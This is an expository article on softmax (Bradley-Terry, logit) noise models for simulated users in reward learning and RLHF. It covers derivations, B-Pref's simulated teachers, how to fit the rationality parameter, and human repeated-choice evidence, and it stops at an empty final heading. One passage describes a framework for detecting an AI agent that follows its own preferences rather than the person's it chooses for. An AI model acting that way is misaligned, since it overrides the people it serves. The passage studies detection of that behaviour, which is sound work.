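# Simulating users with the softmax choice rule, and making trained models robust to real human noise

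## Simulated users and the softmax choice rule

A simulated user is a program that produces choices, ratings or replies in place of a person, so that developers can train or test another system without asking people every time. Because people make mistakes, a simulated user needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how often and in what pattern choices depart from the best option. The usual noise model is the softmax choice rule, under which the user picks better options more often than worse ones and every error is random noise of one fixed form.

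Real people also make errors that the softmax rule doesn't produce. A system that does well with a softmax user may have learned what people want, or only something that holds for the simulated user. Telling these apart requires knowing what the rule assumes.

### Why developers simulate users

Simulated users are practical because a program can answer a million comparisons overnight, while a person takes minutes to compare two long answers and expects to be paid. The other big advantage is that the designer of a simulation sets the user's utility, a number for how good an option is to the user, so there is a right answer to check the trained system against. With a real person, an experimenter sees only the choices.

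Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, relied on this when they asked whether a robot learns more from demonstrations or from comparisons. They built eight small grid worlds, held four of them out for testing, and repeated the experiment with 50 different true reward functions. After each of ten rounds of questions they measured regret: how much true reward the robot lost by acting on the reward it had inferred. Demonstrations helped most at the start and comparisons helped later, for fine-tuning. Nobody could compute regret for a real person, whose true reward is unknown. (The algorithm treated every answer in this experiment as error-free, so the result says little about noise.)

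Developers use simulated users, or the choice rule inside them, in three ways. First, a simulated user can answer the questions that produce a learner's training data. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, write that the labels come from "a user (either human, or a proxy)", and the same equation applies to both. Second, developers can test a finished system by having it interact with a simulated user whose utilities they know. Third, they can use the rule without a simulated user. Real people make the choices, and the learner infers their preferences by assuming that they choose according to the softmax rule.

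A wrong noise model causes a different problem in each case. During training, the system can learn an artifact, a regularity in the responses that comes from the simulator rather than from people. During testing, the system doesn't change, but its score is wrong. During inference, the answers are genuine, but the learner infers the wrong preferences from them. Researchers call this misspecification, a mismatch between the noise model a learner assumes and the process that produced the choices.

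### The rule and a worked case

Suppose a user faces a menu S, and option i on that menu has utility u<sub>i</sub>. Under the softmax rule the user picks option i with probability

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp(\beta u_i)}{\sum_{k \in S} \exp(\beta u_k)}$$

Here exp is the exponential function, which is always positive and grows by a factor of about 2.72 each time its input rises by one. The sum in the denominator runs over every option on the menu, including i, and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how noisy the choices are.

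When two options have utilities 1 and 0 and β is 1, the exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so the user picks the better option with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. With β at 0, the user picks each option half the time. With β at 5, the user picks the better option 99.3% of the time. Only the product of β and utility enters the formula, so doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale the designer has chosen for the utilities.

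Economists call the softmax choice rule the logit model, psychologists often call it the Luce rule, and roboticists usually call it the Boltzmann-rational model. Several fields arrived at it separately and justify it in different ways.

### Pairs: Bradley-Terry and reward models

The two-option case is the oldest. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it is now named after them. Each item has a positive strength π, and item i beats item j with probability π<sub>i</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>). Writing each strength as exp(βu) gives the softmax rule for two options. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* reports early applications in food technology, marketing research and sports.

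One way to derive the model is to require that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 4 to 1. Good proposed this condition in 1955, and Hamilton and colleagues show that it leads to the Bradley-Terry formula.

AI developers mostly run the model in reverse. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks one, and a reward model, which is a model trained on such choices to predict how much a user values an output, learns from the picks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard training loss for one comparison:

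$$\log\bigl(1 + \exp(-(r^{+} - r^{-}))\bigr)$$

where r<sup>+</sup> is the score of the response that the annotator chose and r<sup>−</sup> the score of the other. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the response that scores one point lower, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the total small. For a single pair on which annotators split 73 to 27, the total is smallest when the scores differ by exactly 1. So the loss recovers the utility gap that a softmax user with β = 1 would have started from.

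The developer then trains a policy, the system's rule for what to do or say in each situation, to earn high scores from the reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the ability to evaluate the reward model in isolation as a benefit of this two-step design. Simulated users can make the results of that evaluation look too good. If a softmax user supplies the answers and a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from them, the learner's assumption about noise is true by construction. A good result then confirms that the fitting procedure works on data of that kind, but not that people produce such data.

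### Whole menus: Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general rule from his choice axiom, which relates choices from a small menu to choices from a larger one. Suppose someone offered tea, coffee and juice picks tea half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If juice is removed, the axiom requires tea and coffee to keep their 2:1 ratio, so the person now picks tea with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. In general, an option's probability in the smaller menu is its probability in the full menu divided by the total full-menu probability of the options that remain.

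The formula follows from the axiom if we define each option's strength π as its probability of being chosen from the full menu, or any fixed multiple of that. An option's probability of being chosen from a given menu is then its strength divided by the sum of the strengths on that menu. Luce did not expect this to hold everywhere. According to Hamilton and colleagues, he thought that when people make complex choices by narrowing down the options in stages, the outcome would probably depend on how they group the options.

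The axiom gives each option a strength π, not a utility. When an analyst fits the model to observed choices, writing π as exp(βu) only relabels it, because any positive number is the exponential of something. In a simulation, the designer sets the utilities first, so the exponential form is a real assumption about behavior. If one answer is worth 1 and another 0, for example, it implies odds of 2.72 to 1 when β = 1. *The axiomatic foundation of logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) lists the conditions this assumption requires. Besides Luce's condition on menus, relative choice probabilities must stay the same when one adds a constant to all utilities, relabels the options, or changes the utility of some third option. Breitmoser reviews the behavioral evidence and finds that typical experiments seem to violate the last two conditions.

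### Utility plus noise: McFadden

Economists derive softmax differently, from random noise. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, developed the version they still use. In it, a person always picks the option with the highest total, which is the option's utility plus a random term that the analyst can't see. If the random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule.

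When β is 1, the noise is a standard Gumbel draw, which falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). If option 1 has total t, it is chosen when every rival's total is below t. The draws are independent, so the rivals' probabilities multiply to exp(−exp(−t) × the sum of the rivals' exp(u)). Weighting this product by the probability density of option 1's total at t and integrating over t gives exp(u<sub>1</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(u) over the whole menu. A wider noise distribution corresponds to a smaller β.

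The psychologist Marley had already shown that this kind of noise leads to the logit formula. McFadden proved the converse, that within this family of models the formula holds only if the noise has this distribution. It is less clear how much the distribution's exact shape matters. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues report that for paired comparisons it usually comes out very similar to the logit model when both are fitted. The assumption that the noise is independent across options matters much more. If two options are near-copies, a person's unexplained liking for one probably extends to the other, so their noise is not independent and the multiplication step fails.

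The derivation also doesn't specify what the noise is. McFadden, looking back in Access Magazine, described a population with a distribution of tastes, in which a change in cost tips some people from one option to another. In that case, 73% means that 73 people in a hundred choose the first option, and each of them might choose it every time. A simulated softmax user instead draws fresh noise for every question, so the same user chooses the second option 27% of the time. A survey that asks each person once can't distinguish these two cases, but the difference matters for a system that questions the same user repeatedly.

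### The maximum-entropy argument

Jeon and colleagues justify the softmax rule without an axiom about menus or a particular noise distribution. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available option by ε on average. Many patterns of choice have that same average shortfall. The principle of maximum entropy, which comes from statistical physics, selects the pattern that is as spread out as the known facts allow, because any other would assume information we don't have.

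The softmax rule maximizes the entropy −Σ p log p over choice probabilities p, subject to the constraint that expected reward equals the maximum minus ε. β is the value that makes the constraint hold. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a smaller β. In the example with utilities 1 and 0, a person who loses 0.27 on average has β = 1, and one who loses 0.5 has β = 0, which is random choice. A person who loses more than 0.5 does worse than chance and has a negative β.

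Jeon and colleagues then identify ε with satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people take an option that is good enough instead of comparing all of them to find the best. They conclude that satisficing and the softmax rule are "in fact equivalent".

The theorem holds, but the equivalence depends on replacing Simon's threshold, which applies to each option the person considers, with a constraint on the average value over many choices. For example, suppose a person looks at three options worth 0, 0.8 and 1 in random order and takes the first one worth at least 0.7. This person takes the middle option half the time, the best option half the time and never the worthless one, for an average of 0.9. A softmax user with β = 3 also averages 0.9, but picks the best option 63% of the time, the middle one 34% and the worthless one 3%.

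If the options always appear in the same order, as on a web page, the satisficer and the softmax user differ even more, because the satisficer now takes the same option every time while the softmax user's choice probabilities stay the same. So the argument holds for someone who knows only the average shortfall. Someone who also knows that the person reads from the top and stops early can add that fact as a constraint, and the spread-out pattern that fits both facts is generally no longer softmax.

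### Five commitments

A designer who simulates a user with the softmax rule makes five assumptions about people. The derivations above don't all include the same ones, and none includes the third.

1. Only utilities matter. The formula has no place for wording, order on the screen, tiredness or what the user saw a minute ago. It rules out framing effects, changes of choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently, unless the designer writes them into the utilities.

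2. Errors depend only on utility gaps. A choice between 1 and 0 has the same error rate as one between 101 and 100. It also doesn't matter why a question is hard. If a subtle flaw in a long proof costs as much utility as an obvious typo, the softmax user catches both equally often.

3. Repeated answers are independent. When Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback, they multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if each answer is a fresh draw given the person's reward function. Asking again then always helps. At 73% accuracy per answer, the majority of eleven answers is right about 95% of the time. A systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction, would survive all eleven.

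4. The odds between two options ignore the rest of the menu. Give the user with utilities 1 and 0 a second option worth 0. The odds of the best option against either of the others stay at 2.72 to 1, so its share drops from 73% to 58%, even if the newcomer is a copy of what was already there.

5. Every option keeps some probability. With β = 1, an option ten points worse than its only rival still wins about once in 22,000 choices. This is harmless in pairs, but it adds up on long menus. Put one good option among a thousand that are each five points worse, and the user finds the good one only 13% of the time.

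In practice, the set of options is often large. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the person could have taken, and a spoken instruction as a choice among all the instructions the robot might understand.

### The rule in current work

Researchers still simulate people this way. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) asks whether an AI agent choosing for someone follows that person's preferences or its own. In the model, the agent follows the person's softmax rule with some probability and otherwise follows a softmax rule with different utilities. (Suleymanov's "utility" is the strength π from above.) An analyst who sees both the person's choices and the agent's can work out how often the agent follows the person's rule and what its own utilities are. The person's choices may be synthetic, and Suleymanov argues in a footnote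 that the softmax assumption is therefore not a substantive restriction.

That is fair as long as the person is hypothetical. However, the method detects a second set of utilities by looking for odds that shift with the menu, and such shifts violate the fourth commitment. Suleymanov also considers the case where the analyst sees only the agent's choices. If the real person's odds shift with the menu, an agent that copied them perfectly would show the same shifts, and the analyst could mistake these for the agent's own preferences.

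Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, model each annotator as a softmax user with separate utilities and independent Gumbel noise, but the pooled answers need not follow the softmax rule. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, all with very little noise. Then about two thirds of the pooled answers favor A over B, two thirds favor B over C, and two thirds favor C over A. No single set of scores can reproduce this pattern, because all three score gaps would have to be positive, yet the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. A developer who replaces a varied group of annotators with one softmax user therefore leaves out some of their disagreement, even if every annotator follows the rule exactly.

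## Writing the simulated user: utilities, β and error terms

The designer of a softmax user has to decide what the utilities measure, what scale they are on, how large β is, and whether to add kinds of error that the softmax rule doesn't produce. These choices together, not β alone, determine how often the user is wrong and on which questions.

### What the utility measures

In robotics, the utility usually comes from an existing reward function. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, has standard tasks where a simulator gives a reward at every time step. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated users on four of these tasks, using the total reward over a short clip of behavior as the clip's utility.

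The drawback is that engineers often design such rewards to make learning easier. The four tasks have dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress, such as moving a robot's gripper closer to a button. Someone who watches two clips in which the robot never presses the button may not care which gripper came closer, but the simulated user is still more likely to choose the clip with the higher total reward.

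Designers can also invent the utilities. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, want to tune assistive robots such as exoskeletons to the individual wearer. They gave each of 30 simulated wearers its own randomly drawn function that assigns a reward to a set of physical outcomes (eight by default). This avoids committing to one theory of what wearers want, although the default functions are all smooth, so a small change in outcome never causes a big jump in reward.

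### Only β times the gap matters

For two options whose utilities differ by a gap d, the softmax user picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). With β = 1, gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3 give 55%, 73% and 95% correct choices. If the designer switches to a scale on which all the utilities are ten times larger, the ranking of the options stays the same, but with β still at 1 the user is right 88% of the time on the smallest gap and more than 99.9% of the time on the other two.

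A paper that reports β = 1 without the utility scale hasn't reported how noisy its simulated user is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that many papers don't mention β at all. Leaving β out is equivalent to setting it to 1, so the noise level then depends on the reward's units.

It is better to fix the utility scale before choosing β. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) gives the worst consequence a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The designer can then pick an accuracy p for one utility gap d and solve for β = ln(p/(1 − p))/d. A user who is right 80% of the time at a gap of 0.2 needs β = 6.9. The same β makes the user right 99.9% of the time at a gap of 1, and the designer can't change the second figure without changing the first. If real people are right 80%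 of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 90% of the time at a gap of 1, no value of β fits both.

Because accuracy depends heavily on the gap, results also depend on which pairs the experimenter asks about. Park and Collins sorted their test pairs by the true difference in reward. On a test set balanced across difficulty levels, their method needed about 413 questions to predict 90% of preferences correctly. On a set without the closest pairs, it needed about 50.

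### SimTeacher, line by line

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes B-Pref as the first benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from comparisons instead of a given reward. Several earlier experiments used a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with more reward. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and wrote a program called SimTeacher, which takes two clips and follows these steps.

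1. **Skip.** If even the better clip's total reward is below a threshold, the teacher gives no answer and the learner discards the pair. This represents a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. **Equal.** If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, the teacher calls the clips equal, and the learner records half a vote for each.
3. **Recency weighting.** Otherwise the teacher recomputes both totals, multiplying the reward from k steps before the end by γ<sup>k</sup>. With γ = 0.9, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the weight. With γ = 1, all steps count equally.
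4. **Softmax draw.** The teacher picks a clip at random, with softmax probabilities computed from the weighted totals and β.
5. **Flip.** With probability ε, the teacher reports the opposite of what it picked.

Because of this order, steps 1 and 2 use the unweighted totals, so the simulated teacher gives the start of a clip less weight when choosing between clips but full weight when deciding whether they are equal. Recency weighting also shrinks the totals. With γ = 0.9, the weights on fifty steps add up to about 10 instead of 50, so adding recency weighting to a softmax user also makes that user noisier, unless the designer raises β to compensate.

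Softmax errors almost disappear when one option is much better, while flips are equally common on every pair that gets past the first two steps. The table gives the share of correct answers at four utility gaps.

| Utility gap | Softmax, β = 1 | 10% flips, otherwise perfect | Softmax, β = 1, plus 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 90% | 54% |
| 1 | 73% | 90% | 68% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
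| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% | 90% |

Flips represent accidents such as pressing the wrong key. A designer needs them to simulate a user who judges close pairs well but occasionally gets an obvious one wrong, because a β high enough for the close pairs removes nearly all errors on the obvious ones.

### What B-Pref found, and what came later

Lee and colleagues compared six teachers. The oracle never errs, and each of the other five differs from it in one way. The softmax teacher has β = 1, the mistake teacher flips 10% of its answers, and the myopic teacher uses γ = 0.9. The last two are a skipping teacher and one that reports ties. (An appendix lists the mistake teacher's flip rate as 0. This is almost certainly a misprint, since it would make that teacher identical to the oracle.)

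In two of the four tasks, a two-legged or four-legged figure had to walk. In the other two, a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object into place. The experimenters ran two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, ten times in each setting. They scored the walking tasks by dividing the agent's true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, and the arm tasks by counting successes.

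Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal teachers, and often did poorly with the softmax and mistake teachers. On the four-legged task, skipping and reporting ties even worked better than the oracle's perfect answers. This is plausible because an oracle that must choose between two nearly equal clips counts a tiny difference as much as a large one.

The poor results with the softmax teacher are more surprising, because both algorithms fit a Bradley-Terry reward model and so already assume noise of that form. They probably did poorly because noisy answers carry less information and the number of questions was fixed. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the model toward 95% confidence in each answer instead of 100%, helped only slightly with the mistake teacher.

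Rewards are on different scales in different tasks, so Lee and colleagues set the skip and equal thresholds at a tenth of the total reward the current policy gets on average over a clip of that length. As a result, the teacher can answer the same pair differently as the agent improves. But they kept β at 1 in all four tasks, so the softmax teacher makes errors at a different rate in each, and a low score in one task may only mean that its rewards are smaller and the teacher therefore made more errors.

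Experiments since B-Pref (2021) have used harsher and more varied settings. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) kept the mistake teacher but raised its flip rate in steps to 30%, and added a running task and a hammering task. At 30% flips, PEBBLE succeeded at pressing the button 22% of the time, compared with 80% for the RIME algorithm. RIME discards answers that its reward model rates as unlikely and reverses those to which the model gives less than one chance in a thousand.

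That works well when the surprising answers are flips. But if a person consistently values something that the reward model doesn't capture, the algorithm could discard or reverse those answers too. Cheng and colleagues also tested the other B-Pref teachers except the softmax one, and ran a small trial in which five students disagreed with a hand-written reward on nearly 40% of pairs. They call for simulated noise that is closer to human noise.

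Park and Collins vary more aspects of the simulated user. Their simulated wearers evaluate outcomes with noise, and in some runs their bodies adapt to the robot, so the same assistance has different effects later. They also replaced the default utility functions with three other families of functions that the learner wasn't built for. After 1,000 questions, the error in predicting preferences was between 6.4% and 7.7% for all four families. Park and Collins have not yet tested the method on people.

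### Longer clips make a softmax user more accurate

B-Pref adds up the rewards in each clip, so the utility gap grows with clip length. Suppose one clip earns 0.1 more reward per step than the other, and β = 1. On 10-step clips the gap is 1 and the softmax user is right 73% of the time. On 50-step clips the gap is 5 and the user is right 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues used 50-step clips for walking and 25-step clips for the robot arm, so the same difference per step would give 99% accuracy for walking and 92% for the robot arm.

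B-Pref's teachers are all simulated, so its results can't show whether people also become more accurate on longer clips. A longer clip contains more evidence, but it is also harder to remember, and people may judge the average quality of the behavior instead of the total. Each possibility requires a different simulated user. In the table, one clip is always better by 0.1 per step.

| How the user judges a clip | Correct on 10 steps | Correct on 50 steps |
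|---|---|---|
| Total reward, β = 1 | 73% | 99% |
| Total reward with recency weighting, γ = 0.9, β = 1 | 66% | 73% |
| Total reward, with a separate perception error at each step | 73% | about 90% |
| Average reward per step, β = 10 | 73% | 73% |

In the third row I set the noise to match the first row at 10 steps. The perception errors partly cancel, so the noise grows only with the square root of the clip's length, while the gap grows in proportion to the length.

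An experimenter could tell these users apart by showing people short and long clips with the same difference per step. Without such data, a designer who changes the clip length can at least check whether the results still hold after adjusting β to keep accuracy constant. In this example, 50-step clips would need β = 0.2 to bring the first user back to 73% accuracy.

### Fitting β to data

A designer can estimate β from people's choices instead of picking a value. The simplest method is calibration, in which the experimenter tells people what each outcome is worth, asks them to choose accordingly, and finds the β that makes their choices most probable. For choices between two outcomes, this means minimizing the loss used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model, with the scores replaced by β times the known utilities, so β is the only parameter to fit. If the two utilities differ by the same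 amount in every question, the estimate is the log-odds of a correct choice divided by that difference.

Helzner proves that a positive β is identifiable, meaning that only one value of β fits the choice probabilities, if the utilities are known and at least one menu contains options with different utilities. The log-odds between two such options equal β times the difference in their utilities, so dividing the log-odds by that difference gives β.

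If the utilities are unknown, this no longer works, because choices depend only on the product of β and the utility gap. Park and Collins estimate β and the reward function together from the same answers. Their model separates the two using a prior, an assumption about which values are likely, made before seeing any data. This doesn't harm predictions of choices, but the resulting β can't be compared with one from another study.

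β also has no best finite estimate when a person never errs, because a larger β always fits better. Twenty correct answers out of twenty at a utility gap of 1 rule out a very small β, but they fit β = 10 and β = 1,000 about equally well. Helzner again uses a prior, and the estimate then depends heavily on it. A calibration test that is too easy will cause this problem.

Estimating β takes a fair number of questions, even with a good test. If β is 1 and every gap is 1, twenty answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.5, and a hundred answers reduce it to 0.23. The most informative questions are those that people get right about 92% of the time. Near-ties and very easy questions are less informative because people would get about half of the near-ties and nearly all of the very easy questions right under almost any plausible β.

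The questions should also cover several gaps. At a gap of 1, a person who is right 73% of the time could be a softmax user with β = 1 or a perfect judge who flips 27% of the answers. At a gap of 3, the softmax user is right 95% of the time, while the other is still right 73% of the time. Estimating the other error terms also requires varied questions. For recency weighting, for instance, an experimenter needs some clips in which the good part comes early and others in which it comes late.

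Calibration also assumes that people are as accurate with values they have been given as with their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A person adding up points from a table may make arithmetic mistakes more or less often than they misjudge which of two essays is more helpful.

### Default, fitted and true β compared

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting β is worth the effort. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, where each color had a reward. The people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of paths, or chose when to stop a robot on its route. A learner first fitted β to 20 calibration answers, five for each of four known rewards, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more answers. The experimenters compared this learner with a default learner that assumed β = 1 and an oracle learner that knew the true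 β.

Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1, the default learner did considerably worse than the fitted one, which nearly matched the oracle. When they were less noisy than β = 1, the default learner lost little.

To see why, suppose a person slips and chooses an option worth 1 less than the best one. Under the true utilities, the probability of that choice is at most exp(−β). A learner that assumes β = 1 puts it at no more than 0.37, so the slip is unsurprising. A learner that assumes β = 10 puts it at no more than 0.00005, so a single slip nearly rules out the true utilities. Underestimating β only makes the learner treat good answers as weaker evidence than they are. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side. Their advice suits a developer who needs good decisions, but in the same simulations, too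 low a β made the inferred reward values less accurate, even though the resulting behavior was about as good.

The level of β also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. Jeon and colleagues, whose simulated users made no errors, found demonstrations most useful at the start. Ghosal and colleagues found demonstrations more informative than comparisons when people are accurate, but less informative when people are very noisy. A demonstration can go wrong in many ways, most of which reveal little about what the person wanted.

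### When a fitted β can't stand in for a bias

The same study also simulated people with systematic errors, who planned with distorted values and then chose by the softmax rule with β = 1. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with an extremal bias paid attention mainly to the most intense moment, and optimists believed good outcomes were more likely than they were. The oracle learner now knew the exact bias, while the fitted learner still assumed ordinary softmax noise.

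Fitting β helped with demonstrations from myopic people and from people with the extremal bias, though it often fell well short of the oracle. For people with both biases, the default learner's regret was 0.37, the fitted learner's 0.11 and the oracle's 0.05, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures may be noise. Fitting β did not help with optimists.

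The optimists' best-fitting β changed a lot between reward functions, so a value fitted during calibration didn't carry over to a new reward function. The softmax rule couldn't imitate extreme optimists well under any reward function tested.

Severe myopia caused a different problem, which was that many rewards explained the behavior about equally well. As a result, the fitted learner did worse than the oracle, even though β was stable across rewards and the softmax rule fitted the behavior closely. A stable β and a close fit are therefore not enough to show that the inferred utilities are right. Fitting β to biased choices usually makes the learner give them less weight, which limits the errors they cause, but it doesn't identify the direction of the bias.

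Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the experimenters inferred each reward with a β fitted on the other four. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the figure move six steps a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and more so when the learner could choose which kind of question to ask (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The errors came from real people, but the group was very small. The participants were following rewards shown on the screen, so the study doesn't show that a β fitted this way describes how people choose according to their own preferences.

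## Comparing simulated noise with human decision noise

An experimenter can't count a person's errors without knowing their utilities. The experimenter can, however, repeat a question after seconds, days or weeks and count reversals, which are the times the person switches to the other option. The softmax rule makes definite predictions about reversals, some of which hold whatever the person's utilities are.

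### What a reversal rate measures

Suppose a person picks their usual option with probability p, independently each time. Two answers then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Experimenters who ask more than twice often report the share of people who changed their answer at least once. For the same amount of noise, that share is higher than the rate at which two answers differ, because each repeat is another chance to change.

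| Picks the usual option | Two answers differ | At least one change in three answers | At least one change in four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 34% |
| 80% | 32% | 48% | 59% |
| 73% | 39% | 59% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Repeats also separate noise from disagreement, which a survey that asks each person once can't do. If 73% of a group's answers favor option A, two people picked at random disagree 39% of the time. Softmax users with identical utilities would disagree with their own earlier answers just as often, and people with firm opinions never would. In general, the difference between the two rates is twice the variance of p across people. Fitting a single β to one answer per person treats all of the disagreement as noise. (AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback, models the two separately, with several different simulated annotators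 and some random flips.)

A person with a low reversal rate is consistent but not necessarily right, because someone who misreads a percentage the same way every time never reverses. People may also remember and repeat their earlier answer, which makes them look less noisy than they are.

### Repeated choices between lotteries

Most of the evidence comes from choices between lotteries, where economists can pay people according to what they choose. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked participants 100 pairwise questions on two separate occasions to find out which theory of risky choice fits best. For many participants, several of the more elaborate theories did not clearly fit better than expected utility, which values a lottery by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability.

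Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, argued that noise makes such theories hard to tell apart and tested whether it decreases with practice. It did for some participants but not others.

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, adapted Hey's lotteries and showed people each pair four times in one session. After excluding 11 participants who failed an attention test, they analyzed 155 people and 47 pairs. Two of the same person's answers to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time. Agreement was 89.8% in Hey's experiment, but that figure is only for neighboring rounds of questions.

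Spicer and colleagues also tested whether the preceding questions cause reversals. Each person saw the questions in two alternating orders. Answers given in the same order agreed no more often than answers given in different orders, so the softmax rule's assumption that preceding questions don't affect a choice holds, at least here.

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) compared two ways of repeating a question. Eighty students chose between lotteries that paid in tokens worth five cents each, and one randomly chosen round determined their pay. In the first part, ten questions came up three times each, separated by other questions, and the students weren't warned about the repeats. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the experimenters told the students this beforehand.

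When the repeats were distant, 90% of the students changed at least one answer, compared with 71% when the repeats were announced and in a row. Nearly all the changes were on four questions that the experimenters had labeled hard because neither lottery was clearly better. On each of these questions, between 39% and 51% of students changed their answer when the repeats were distant, and between 33% and 48% when they were in a row. No more than 6% changed their answer on any other question.

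In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) replied with a reanalysis and three new experiments. In the first experiment, 103 students answered 37 questions four times each, and in 18.8% of cases a student changed their answer to a question at least once. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 19.3% disagreement that Spicer and colleagues found, because theirs is for two answers and this one is for four. If every question were equally noisy, Spicer's participants would have picked their usual option about 89% of the time and these students about 95%. A designer who copied "19%" from one paper without checking the measure could make a simulated user twice or half as noisy as intended.

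### Do errors shrink as the utility gap grows?

People are broadly more consistent when the options differ more in value. Spicer and colleagues found more agreement when the lotteries' average payoffs were further apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this more carefully, using each student's estimated utilities instead of average payoffs. They estimated the utilities from 20 other questions that each student answered only once. Using the same questions would have made the test circular, because a question on which someone often changes their answer would automatically get a small estimated gap. Students were more consistent on questions with wider estimated gaps (a rank correlation of 0.71 across the 37 questions).

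Agranov and Ortoleva concluded the opposite, that utility differences explain little once one knows whether a question is hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the original design could hardly separate utility differences from difficulty, because the average payoffs differ by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones, with nothing in between. When they added 30 questions, most of them in this gap, students changed their answers on 16% of the new questions, compared with 50% of the hard ones and 1.5% of the easy ones.

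This is good evidence that the gap matters, but not that only the gap matters, as the softmax rule requires. Agranov and Ortoleva's questions suggest that other things matter too. One question offered 17 tokens for certain, or 17 tokens plus a 50% chance of one more. The second option is never worse, but it is worth only half a token more on average, yet only 6% of students changed their answer. If everyone is equally noisy, the softmax rule needs a β of about 7.7 per token to match that rate. On one of the hard questions, 45% changed their answer. With the same β, this would imply that students typically valued its two lotteries within about a cent of each other. That might happen on one question, but students changed their answers about as often on all four hard questions.

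A better explanation is that the 17-token question requires no tradeoff. One option is at least as good however the die falls, so even a tiny difference is easy to see. In the hard questions, a person has to weigh a safer payment against a larger one. The regressions in the reply are also consistent with this explanation. On the seven questions taken from the earlier study, the estimated utility gap alone explained 8% of the variation in consistency. Adding labels for hard questions and for questions with a never-worse option raised this to 25%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that the hard label only marks the questions with small gaps. That may be partly right, because utilities estimated from 20 answers are rough, but it doesn't explain why people are so reliable when the gap is half a token.

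People who compare AI outputs probably face the same two kinds of question. If two answers are identical except that one contains a wrong date, a careful reader will choose correctly almost every time, however little the date matters. If one answer is more thorough and the other is clearer, the same reader may choose differently on different occasions. A β fitted to the first kind of question would make a simulated user far too consistent on the second.

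The lotteries also give a rough estimate of how often people make mistakes on obvious questions. The students changed 1.5% of their answers over four repeats, which corresponds to picking the wrong option about 0.4% of the time. B-Pref's mistake teacher flips 10% of its answers, about 25 times that rate. However, the students had passed a comprehension test and were choosing between short rows of numbers for money. Tired annotators reading long answers may well make mistakes more often.

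Utilities that leave out personal taste cause the opposite problem. In one hard question, the two lotteries had the same average payoff. Asked three times, a softmax user whose utility is the average payoff would change its answer at least once 75% of the time. Only 51% of students did, probably because many consistently preferred either the safer or the riskier lottery. The simulated user would be too noisy, and raising β wouldn't help, because its utility gap is zero.

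### Are repeated errors independent?

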